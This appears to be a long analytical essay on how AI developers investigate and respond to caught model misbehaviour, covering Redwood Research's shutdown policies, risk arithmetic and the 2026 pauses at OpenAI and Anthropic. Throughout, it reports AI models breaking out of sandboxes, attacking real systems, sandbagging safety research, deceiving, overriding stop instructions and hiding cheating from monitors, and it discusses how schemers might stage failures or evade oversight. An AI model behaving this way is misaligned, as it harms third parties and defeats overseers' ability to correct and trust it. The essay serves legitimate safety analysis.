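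AISI's later findings also cast some doubt on how reliably clear evidence stops the model. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a GitHub project, using fake accounts to persuade the project's owner to accept it. The rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers specified that the owner was a real person. In Anthropic's experiment, one unambiguous line had stopped the original attack every time. The model may respond differently to a technical statement about a machine than to a statement about a person, or the two teams' test setups may explain the difference. Until the reason is known, overseers should not count on a plain statement of fact to stop the model.

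### Comparing the methods

An investigator can also question the model or examine its internal activity. Anthropic did both with Mythos 5, in addition to resampling and closely reading its reasoning.

| Method | What it showed about Mythos 5 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading its reasoning | It nearly always called real systems simulated | The reasoning may leave out or excuse the real cause |
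| Questioning it | Its answers contradicted each other | The answers depend on the wording and the supposed audience |
| Resampling with edits | Its stated belief changed, but its conduct hardly did | The edited situations are artificial |
| Reading its internals | It may have had doubts it did not write down | The tools can invent explanations |

Reading the model's reasoning is the natural place to start, because it suggests explanations an investigator might not think of. But the reasoning was also the source of the July error, and it had misled some of Anthropic's monitors in the same way.

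Questioning a model takes little effort, and a contradiction can be revealing. When the investigators described a question as a private note that the operators would not read, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. The research model admitted at least some bias every time they asked whether it had treated the evidence unfairly. But an admission may only show that the model tends to agree with the person questioning it. When the investigators asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to attack the company, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it admitted every time that it had none.

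Questioning would work least well on a model that hides its behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and trained them not to confess when asked directly. Developers would not train a model to do this on purpose, but these models show that a denial is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

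The tools for reading internals gave only weak support. One tool produces a written description of the model's internal activity. Of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the tool described the environment as real in 44 (19%). This is consistent with the model having doubts it did not express, but the tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and Anthropic did not treat the result as decisive.

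Resampling measures what the model does, regardless of what it says about itself, but any edit may have unintended effects. In one experiment, the investigators wrote the opening of the research model's reasoning for it. The model always backed off when the opening said the situation was real, and never did when it said the situation was simulated. But even a neutral opening raised the rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%, so part of any change may come from the interruption itself.

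Macar (2025), in *Thought Branches*, suggests a less artificial method. The investigator samples many continuations and selects those in which the model produced the relevant thought by itself, instead of writing that thought into the record. Macar found that inserted text had small and unstable effects on decisions by comparison. The method also showed that when models blackmail people in tests, sentences about self-preservation in their reasoning have little influence on whether they go through with it, although a reader would naturally take them for the motive.

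Anthropic also relied on language models to classify thousands of reruns and answers, which it could not all check by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons than in single figures. This is sensible because a classifier that is too strict will usually be too strict both with and without an edit, so the difference may still show up even if both percentages are wrong. Comparisons lose this advantage if the edit also affects the classifier, for example by making it label an attack harmless.

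Even after July, Anthropic says that it trusts the model's reasoning and answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. For a question about motive, that ranking seems backwards. Resampling showed that Mythos 5's stated belief could change without its conduct changing, which reading alone could not have established. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that many studies describing misalignment in human terms need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them. An experiment that could have cleared the model but didn't is a good start toward that evidence.

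Another method, which Redwood Research has only proposed so far, is to train a second, usually less capable model to imitate the suspect and then audit the imitator. If the suspect is hiding a fault, the imitator may pick it up but be worse at hiding it. Finding no fault in the imitator would prove little about the suspect, because the fault might not have carried over.

### What was certain, and when

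Anthropic knew what its models had done within about a day of starting its search. Later corrections to the facts of the first three incidents were small: the research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several, and PyPI had removed the malicious software a little sooner than first reported. Working out what the acts meant took almost seven weeks, until 9 September, and reversed part of the original interpretation.

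This is a problem for the catch rule. On the July interpretation there had been no catch, since the models had mostly thought they were doing the exercise. An overseer who waited for a confirmed catch would have kept running the tests through August. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs, because a model reaching real systems was reason enough to stop, whatever its motive.

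The motive matters more for what comes next. If the models were honestly mistaken, sealing the test environments properly would solve most of the problem. If Mythos 5 is reckless, it is likely to cause trouble elsewhere too. Some readers still favoured the honest-mistake explanation after the correction. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* noted that all four incidents came from one outside partner's tests and called them a supply-chain problem rather than four separate model failures.

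The partner's mistake exposed the models to the internet, but it doesn't explain their behavior. AISI deliberately left internet access on in its own tests, and Mythos 5 still targeted outsiders. In Anthropic's simulations of ordinary programming and data work, with no hacking exercise to confuse it, the model tried to get past its sandbox's limits in about 60% of runs.

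## Whether to stop or keep using a model after a confirmed catch

Sealing a faulty test environment won't stop a model from also trying to get past its limits in ordinary programming work. If investigators confirm that such a model broke a rule on purpose, its developer has to decide whether to keep using it.

The simplest plan, which Redwood Research calls catch-then-shut-down, is to stop using the model. This doesn't require deleting it. In a later Redwood Research post on known schemers, Buck Shlegeris says he would leave the model available to a few people who know they can't trust it.

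Redwood argues that releasing a model while being prepared to shut it down makes sense for developers who think scheming is possible but unlikely. If they put the probability at 10%, good monitoring may be worthwhile, while the much heavier precautions that a known schemer needs may not be. Colleagues who disagree about the risk can also agree on this plan, because those who expect no scheming expect never to have to shut anything down.

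### Promising to stop before there is a catch

Redwood wants developers to commit in advance to how they will respond to a confirmed catch, although it admits that this may sound like very little to ask. One reason is that they could then act faster. Suppose a model tries to escape once a day, with a 1% chance of success each time. If its developer keeps it running during three weeks of argument about what to do, there is a 19% chance that it will escape in that time.

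Another reason is pressure from customers. Their contracts may require the developer to pay them whenever the model is unavailable, so Redwood suggests adding a clause that lets the developer suspend access, temporarily or permanently, after evidence of an escape attempt. Such a clause is easier to agree on while nobody expects to use it, because after a catch the developer would be asking each customer to give up money.

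A promise to withdraw a model after a confirmed catch can also distort the investigation. If the model is the company's best product, investigators have a strong reason to find that it was only confused, and Redwood's standard of extreme confidence makes that finding easy to justify. Developers can limit this by deciding beforehand which outsiders will get the transcripts and be able to rerun the model. Anthropic substantially changed its account of its own models between July and September, so others have reason not to rely on a developer's first interpretation. Redwood hopes that evidence others can check would make strong national rules and international cooperation more likely.

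The promise should also distinguish between kinds of catch. Redwood's plan is for schemers, and investigators found little sign of scheming in the 2026 break-ins. Anthropic's alignment researchers write that a model that doesn't notice the harm it is doing needs different safeguards from one that notices and goes ahead anyway. If a model is reckless but not scheming, a developer might reasonably cut off its internet access and keep it away from security work, but keep using it for other jobs.

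### How far the verdict reaches

A conclusion about one run nearly always applies to every copy of the model. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Shlegeris compares AI agents with Google's staff. Probably less than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so when one employee reviews another's sensitive proposal, the reviewer is probably honest. Copies of a model, by contrast, are probably either all scheming or all not scheming, so ending the run that went wrong and starting another achieves very little.

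But a model may misbehave only in certain kinds of work. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that a Claude model Anthropic deliberately trained on faulty environments was no worse than the ordinary version on tasks that did not involve hacking, tests or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape to the internet. Researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader easy to find. In earlier experiments, however, a model that Owain Evans and colleagues trained to write insecure code began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. A developer therefore can't assume that a fault is confined to the job where it appeared. Even if it is, keeping the model to safe jobs may not work for long, since a user can turn almost any job into a graded one by adding a sentence to the prompt.

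Other versions of the model are harder to judge. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to News' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI still hoped to give the same base model further training by reward. Reusing the base makes sense if the fault came from the training that followed it. If a second model built on the same base had the same fault, there would be reason to suspect the base.

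Models trained in similar ways differ in how badly they behave. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated an Anthropic experiment with openly available models. The models consistently learned to cheat for reward, but the wider misbehaviour that followed was severe on some tests and slight or absent on others. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5. GPT-6.2 Astra, the version OpenAI did release, cheated in only 0.8% of a benchmark's trials, the lowest rate of any model tested, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. However, a model that recognised the benchmark as a test would also have scored well.

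A model trained to replace the one that was caught is still suspect, though. Shlegeris imagines a company that catches its model trying to escape, looks for the cause without any principled method, and trains a new model with what it hopes is a fix. He thinks a reasonable observer might see about a 60% chance that the new model is scheming.

It is safer for the developer to start by restricting every model that shares the suspect's training, then release those that do well when investigators put them through the same situation. The restriction also has to cover use by the developer's own staff. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that both of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in July involved models that had never been available to the public. A company that withdrew a model from customers but still let it write the company's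 own code would leave it where it could do the most damage.

### The arithmetic of continued use

Redwood thinks that even a responsible developer might keep using a model it knows to be scheming, because other companies' models may be creating a great deal of risk and this model's work might reduce it. Whether keeping it in use is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to succeed in an attack.

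Shlegeris writes the chance of staying safe as a product. Let c₀ be the probability of catching the model before its first success when the developer has no earlier examples, c₁ the same probability after one catch, c₂ after two, and so on. Then

P(safe) = c₀ × c₁ × c₂ × …

If the developer catches 99% of attempts, the other 1% succeed, and nothing improves, the model has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, which Redwood calls unacceptable. But a developer can learn from each catch. If each one halves the chance that the next attempt will succeed, the risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and their total stays below 2% however many attempts the model makes.

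Halving is a generous assumption, but the result doesn't depend on it as much as one might expect:

| How much each catch cuts the next attempt's chance of success | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 63% |
| By 1% | 47% |
| By 5% | 18% |
| By 10% | 10% |
| By 50% | 2% |

As long as each catch keeps reducing the risk by the same fraction, the total risk is roughly the risk of the first attempt divided by that fraction. If the developer halves the risk five times and then learns nothing more, the total risk over 100 attempts is still only about 5%.

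The initial catch rate matters more. If the developer believes it is 99% but it is actually 95%, halving the risk after each catch leaves a total risk of about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every failed attempt. An unnoticed failure doesn't reduce the risk of the next attempt.

A model that attacks often is likely to be caught early. Redwood gives the example of a model that makes 1,000 attempts over its whole period of use and can't tell early work from late. If the developer carefully oversees the first 0.25% of that work, it has a 92% chance of seeing at least one attempt. With only ten attempts, the chance is 2.5%.

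### When a catch lowers the estimated risk

A catch seems certain to make a model look more dangerous. Redwood has an example in which the estimated risk goes down.

Before training a model, a developer thinks there is a 25% chance that it will be a schemer. If it is, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it will escape at some point, with half of that risk coming before the first catch. The overall risk is 25% × 10% = 2.5%. The developer then catches the model. Several defences independently stopped the attempt, so the developer becomes more confident in them, and it uses the example to improve them. It now thinks a schemer would have a 2% chance of ever escaping. It is also sure that the model is a schemer, so the overall risk is 100% × 2% = 2%.

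The arithmetic is correct, but the 25% is doing much of the work. The catch made scheming four times as probable, so the risk from a schemer had to fall more than fourfold for the total to go down. A developer that had been less suspicious would need a larger fall. With Redwood's other figures unchanged, the totals are:

| Probability of scheming before the catch | Overall risk before | Overall risk after |
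|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 2% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 2% |

The catch is good news only for a developer that had put the probability above 20%. The risk doubles to 20% for a developer that had put it at 10%, Redwood's example of someone who might sensibly plan to shut down.

The catch alone also does not justify the fall from 10% to 2%. Suppose the developer's 5% estimate for an escape before the first catch reflected two possibilities: a 79% chance that its defences are good and let 1% of schemers escape, and a 21% chance that they are poor and let 20% escape. Good defences were 99% likely to produce a catch and poor ones 80% likely, so a catch lowers the estimate only to about 4.4%. Any larger fall has to be based on the details of the catch, such as how many defences would have stopped the attempt and how far the model got. Redwood accepts that these details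 could instead raise the estimate. If the model came close to succeeding, the developer should shut it down.

Even if the risk does fall from 2.5% to 2% after the catch, the developer should compare the 2% with the risk it would run without this model, not with the earlier 2.5%. A developer that had been right to accept 2.5% might accept 2% for the same benefits, but the benefits have probably shrunk because it now has to check everything the model produces.

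Redwood's intended benefit, reducing the danger from other AIs, may be the hardest to get from a schemer. GPT-6 Astra did worse on programming tasks that OpenAI presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as work on making AI more capable. It met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and 16% on the others, according to figures thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI had no evidence that this was strategic, and one of its researchers suggested that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. A real schemer would have a stronger motive to do such work badly.

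A year after Redwood's example, Shlegeris gave a more pessimistic estimate. He suspects that continued use would add one to five times as much risk as the developer had already run before the catch. In the example, a schemer had a 5% chance of escaping before its first catch, so his estimate implies a further 5% to 25% risk, compared with the 2% that the example assumes. He offers his estimate as a guess, and the gap between the two figures suggests that the added risk is very uncertain.

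### A minimum policy

Shlegeris says companies should use known schemers only in truly desperate circumstances. He also sets out the minimum he thinks a reasonable company would do if a model did something as serious as trying to escape or sabotaging research in normal use.

1. The company tells the public.
2. It halts virtually all use of that model and of every other model that is about as capable or more so.
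3. It puts such a model back into use only if independent experts in AI safety, with no conflict of interest, believe that this is the company's best way to reduce risk. If a government has appointed a suitable group, the company uses that one.
4. Before the model returns, the company publishes the decision, the reasons for it and the names of the people in the group.

The second step goes well beyond withdrawing the model that was caught, because the company's other advanced models probably had similar training. If one of them is also scheming, its abilities make it at least as dangerous. This wider scope makes the policy very expensive, so it depends even more than catch-then-shut-down on the company's willingness to confirm a catch.

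The policy still applies if the company believes it has found out why the model was scheming and has corrected the fault in a replacement, because researchers are only beginning to measure how training produces such faults. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, proposes a way to work out which training pressures make an unwanted trait more common. It notes that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject. A company with one catch and one plausible explanation of the cause should expect that explanation to be wrong fairly often.

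In the third step, the experts decide whether using the model would reduce risk, so lost revenue is not a reason to bring it back. Their independence would need protecting. OpenAI allowed outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face attack but chose what they could examine. Experts working under those terms could approve a model without having seen the worst of what it did. Appointing the experts before a catch would help, because a company with its main products switched off will want an answer quickly.

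### What a caught example teaches

Once a developer has caught a real attempt, it can look for similar situations in which the model does the same thing, check which safeguards detected the attempt, and use the example to improve its monitors. In preliminary experiments, Shlegeris found that a single real example substantially improved classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The developer can then use a better monitor to search old records for failed attempts that went unnoticed. Redwood suggests saving money by rereading only the 10% of past actions that had looked most suspicious.

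Shlegeris thinks that 10 to 1,000 caught attempts would probably be enough to remove most of the risk of further ones, either by training the model not to make them or by some cleverer method. The range is wide because nobody has trained a real schemer out of scheming. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes a study of an easier problem, in which researchers trained a model to give deliberately poor answers. When other researchers trained it to imitate ten verified correct answers, they recovered 83% to 99% of its hidden ability. Rewarding it for correct answers to the same ten questions failed, because it never tried a correct answer and so never earned the reward. Ten examples can therefore be enough to undo most of this behavior, depending on how the developer uses them. But the researchers could mark the answers to see whether the training had worked,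 whereas a developer has no comparable way to check whether a model has given up on escaping.

### How training can hide the behaviour

A developer that trains a model on its caught attempts may teach it to stop making them, or to make them only where the developer can't see. The two outcomes look the same at first because the monitors stop flagging attempts in either case.

Google came across an example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on the model, which included looking back at a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had also affected the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of words associated with cheating fell by 61%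 over the course of training, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had more than halved. In a comparable run where Google stopped the penalty from reaching the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors.

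A penalty can have this effect even when it isn't aimed at the reasoning. In the experiment with openly available models, researchers added a standard penalty for drifting far from the model's original behaviour. The models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning made it look as if they were solving the problem honestly. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found that training by reward can strengthen a model's tendency to behave differently depending on whether anyone is overseeing it. The paper links this to earlier findings that a model learns to connect a behaviour with a cue if the behaviour appears in training only alongside that cue. A developer that punishes a forbidden act only in the situations where it catches the model may be providing such a cue.

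Shlegeris similarly worries that a model can sometimes infer from its training what its developer knows. If it learns that one kind of attack was caught, it may switch to another, so he suggests that developers may do better to train the monitor on the example instead of the agent. The agent would remain as dangerous as before, but it would keep doing things the developer has learned to recognise.

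In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained a model to say when a hint in the question had influenced its answer, then rewarded it in further training for following misleading hints. Afterwards, 6% of its responses were undetected cheating, compared with 88% without the first step and 99% when the first step instead trained the model to resist the hints. The model still cheated often, but it mentioned the hints' influence 94% of the time. An overseer can do much more with a model that cheats openly than with one that has learned to look honest. However, the experiments used simple hints, and a scheming model would have its own reasons to stay silent.

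OpenAI's researcher drew a similar lesson from GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety tasks, which the company's monitors had not flagged as misalignment. He warned that misalignment may become harder to detect as developers reduce its visible forms. A lack of monitor alerts is therefore much weaker evidence of alignment after a developer has trained a fault away.

### Whether developers would stop

These plans only help if companies carry them out, and Shlegeris doubts that they would. He recalls that when Redwood began this research in 2023, there was some appetite for regulation, and companies were talking semi-seriously about justifying their deployments to outside reviewers. He now expects companies that use known schemers to be less responsible than his minimum policy requires.

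In 2026, developers paused models and canceled a release, but these were fairly easy cases. GPT-6.1 Astra had no customers yet, and its predecessor had been out for less than a month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. The cancellation is weak evidence of what a company would do with a model that earned most of its revenue.

A developer can also stop using a model for a while without fixing the underlying problem. OpenAI took the model from the speedrun offline to build new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praised that decision but did not accept monitoring as a lasting answer to a model that keeps trying to get round its restrictions. He wrote that a company that patches each case without dealing with the cause is "sitting on a time bomb". Redwood would probably agree about the long term,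 since it presents continued use as a way to get through a dangerous period until a more trustworthy model is available. If developers won't stop, that is also a reason to learn as much as possible from each catch, since the lessons would be useful even to a company that had broken its promise.

### Staged failures

A scheming model might make a clumsy attempt on purpose. Its developer would stop the attempt easily, become more confident and perhaps strengthen the wrong defences. In Redwood's example, that confidence accounts for much of the fall in estimated risk, so a staged failure would make the estimate too low.

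Redwood replies that a model that wants to cause a catastrophe has to make a serious attempt eventually, and a developer that keeps testing its defences against the best attacks it can devise should still have a good chance of catching that attempt. Staging a failure also hurts the model's position, because it loses the benefit of the doubt. Staging one would be self-defeating if the model expected to be shut down after the first catch, so this is mainly an objection to continued use. A developer that keeps using the model should at least leave its estimate of the risk unchanged after an easy catch.

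### The model's own interests

If a model works against the people who run it, that is some reason to think it objects to its situation. Nobody knows whether current models have interests that matter morally. If they do, making a model work after it has tried to escape is harder to defend than using one that seems content. Shlegeris finds it even more dubious if the model never consented, and he expects AI companies to be negligent about the question.

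Withdrawing the model doesn't settle the matter, because a model that wants to pursue its goals may object to withdrawal even more. The developer can keep the weights so that it can correct a mistake later. It can also talk to the model. Shlegeris suggests that showing a model the evidence against it could make it more willing to make a deal, such as revealing what it knows in return for something it wants. The developer would have to keep its promise, or later models might learn that such offers are worthless. None of this gives the model a right to stay in use if it endangers people.

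### Catches that the public never sees

Some people also argue that catching models early could make the world less safe, because governments often act only after visible harm. Much of aviation's safety regulation followed fatal crashes, even where people in the industry already knew about the problem. If developers quietly stop every small escape, the public may see nothing until a far more capable model succeeds. People who make this argument also doubt that a company would take drastic action over something only its own safety team had seen.

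Events in 2026 support part of this argument. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action after the attack on Hugging Face. On 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, testified about rogue AI to a Senate subcommittee, and he describes the hearing in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*. If OpenAI's current monitoring had been running in July and had worked as well as the company says, the attack and the hearing might not have happened.

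The main reply is that outsiders would never see many of the worst failures. If a model sabotages its developer's safety research, only the developer is in a position to catch it. Defenders of early catches add that an AI capable of doing great public harm may also be capable of taking control, so waiting for an accident is too dangerous. The Hugging Face attack was serious enough to alarm legislators but fell far short of a catastrophe, which weakens the second argument but not the first.

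Developers can answer much of the objection by publishing what they catch, which is the first step of Shlegeris's policy. OpenAI began doing this in September, when it disclosed six more cases of deceptive behaviour and a framework for reporting misalignment, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). But if a company chooses which catches to report, the public may hear least about the ones that would justify withdrawing a profitable model.

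## What developers did after catches in 2026, and what the law asks

The events of 2026 give some idea of whether developers would stop. Besides OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the changes Anthropic made to its training in the spring, the two companies stopped, restricted or delayed work at least six times:

| Case | What prompted it | Time to notice | What the company stopped | Condition for restarting | Last reported status |
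|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | It got around restrictions, as in the speedrun | Not published | Internal use of the model | New tests, more training, monitoring of whole trajectories | Limited use resumed before 20 July |
| OpenAI, July and August | The Hugging Face attack, and Astra's hacking ability | 8 days from the breach to an alert | Many research runs; some training for two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Largest run still on hold on 26 August |
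| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Not published | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | Break-out tests, and repairs | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, July and August | Models had reached real systems | About three months | Cybersecurity evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Real-time blocking, better isolation | Evaluations and most training resumed by 31 August |
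| Anthropic, October | Milder oversteps on real websites | 72 days for the false police tip | Live internet access in internal evaluations | Evidence that safeguards are reliable | No restart date given |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Not applicable | The start of training for its next model | Better security and alignment | Due to start in January 2027 |

In all six cases, the company itself decided what to stop and when to restart. In July, OpenAI said it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the new restrictions, but it did not say the committee had ordered them.

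### OpenAI's long-running model

The model that posted its speedrun entry on GitHub had also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, so OpenAI had good reason to resume using it. The company has not said when it paused the model or for how long, only that it was back in use several weeks before 20 July.

OpenAI first changed both the model and the system around it. It built new tests from the failures it had seen. After finding that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, it trained this one to remember them. It also added the monitor that reads the whole trajectory and made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

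OpenAI then replayed a small set of jobs in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of the missed cases, the model's commands had stopped responding, and it tried to shut down every process on the machine that it had permission to stop. In another, it explored other machines belonging to its user and tried to get into some belonging to other employees, without a good reason. Neither case looks like scheming, but the first did no harm only because the command timed out before taking effect, so the lack of harm is not evidence that the model had become more careful.

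OpenAI published this account on the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It had added trajectory monitoring to the one model that had caused trouble, while it ran its cybersecurity evaluations without monitors that read the agents' reasoning.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided separately whether each kind of work could safely resume. It also quarantined the research model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

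OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until at least 26 August, while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' alignment. It has since resumed training its most advanced models, but has not made clear publicly whether that includes this run.

OpenAI had another reason for the two-week pause besides the attack. It had early evidence that Astra, which was not involved in the attack, might be a critical cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Forlini reports that this policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level of risk, and that the company described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The pause is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI responds to a catch than the immediate stop in the research clusters.

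Early coverage of the September pause linked it to government websites. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided on the pause hours after disclosing several incidents from the summer. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, which nobody had asked them to do.

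OpenAI later gave a different cause for the pause. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on about 20 September, five days before the disclosure about government websites. The disclosure cannot have caused the pause, though it may explain when the public heard about it.

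When OpenAI announced the pause, it said it would resume training only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI's later account, describes moving training and testing into offline environments and using its strongest models to attack them. In these attacks, the models escaped from sandboxes, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before restarting.

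According to The Tribune, the company also said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That doesn't rule out harder ways, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had kept trying for days. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

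The conditions OpenAI set in August did not keep its models offline. About a month after it announced the end of the first pause, a model was on the internet again, although OpenAI says it contained this incident. If both pauses covered the same work, that work was stopped for about 25 of the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October, a substantial delay for a company competing to release the best model.

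### Anthropic's evaluations and training environments

Before restarting its own cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic added the classifier that blocks escape attempts and moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. It also searched transcripts of recent evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's sandboxes, but it did find various faulty settings that models had used.

It asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules:

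1. Keep the test offline by default, and check the settings before every evaluation.
2. Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
3. Confirm that the task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere.
4. Tell the model which targets and actions are in scope.
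5. Monitor the run as it happens, and end it if the model goes outside that scope.

Under the rules, testers should also write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If someone sets up the test wrongly and the model does have access, the instruction still applies, but the statement about access would be false and give the model a reason to misread the evidence.

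An outsider could check whether a tester had followed most of these rules, but not whether OpenAI has become confident. Anthropic's partners only promise to comply, however, and Anthropic has not said that anyone will check whether they do.

The higher-risk training environments were out of use for several weeks. Anthropic built a similar classifier for them, modified so that training would not reward the model for evading it. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review and others needed a newer version of the classifier.

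### The cut in live internet access

In its October report, Anthropic described four kinds of overstepping: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to avoid a web tool's limits. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved, but withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request.

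The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* gives two examples. Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a scientific tool hosted by a university, found a weakness in one of its scripts and used that weakness to run commands on the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after someone told it to stop before submitting.

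None of these cases would justify withdrawing a model, but together they gave Anthropic a good reason to take its internal evaluations off the live internet. It intends to restore access once it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It has moved some public tests offline and dropped others. The company also tried its new blocking tools on the reported cases, and the tools stopped all of them. Like OpenAI's replay of its long-running model's jobs, this is only a minimum test, because Anthropic already knew about those cases.

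### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text.) Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it.

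The company had made a similar decision in April, before it knew of any break-ins. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new features. Teams could return to their usual work only after meeting strict criteria. Anthropic's reasons were that its models had become attractive to thieves and that its staff were using far more agents than its security systems could handle.

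These decisions respond to a raised level of risk, without anyone having caught or even suspected a particular agent. The November delay is longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses but easier to impose, because it doesn't interrupt a training run. It may not achieve much by itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

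### Released models stayed available

Neither company withdrew a released model in any of the six cases. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack did not affect the availability of its products. Although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, OpenAI mentions a quarantine only for the research model. By September, it had released GPT-6 Astra, from the family of models whose hacking ability had helped prompt the summer's pause.

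Anthropic's pauses applied to pre-release testing and training. Selected partners could still use Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most after the break-ins, without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing rules for these partners.

There is a reasonable defence of this. The break-ins happened in tests where the companies had deliberately reduced their safeguards, and OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make such behaviour far less common. Customers would have lost a useful product because of something it had not done to them. The defence is weaker for the October cases, because some of them came from ordinary internal use and a filter that looks for hacking isn't designed to stop a model from submitting a form.

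### Slow to notice, quick to stop

Developers usually acted fast once they understood what had happened. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing transcripts, but the earliest break-in it found dated from April. OpenAI began stopping the agents behind the Hugging Face attack within hours of the alert on 19 July, but that alert came eight days after the breach. In these cases, earlier detection would have helped more than a stricter rule about when to stop. The exceptions came in May and June, when OpenAI staff saw warning signs and did not stop the work.

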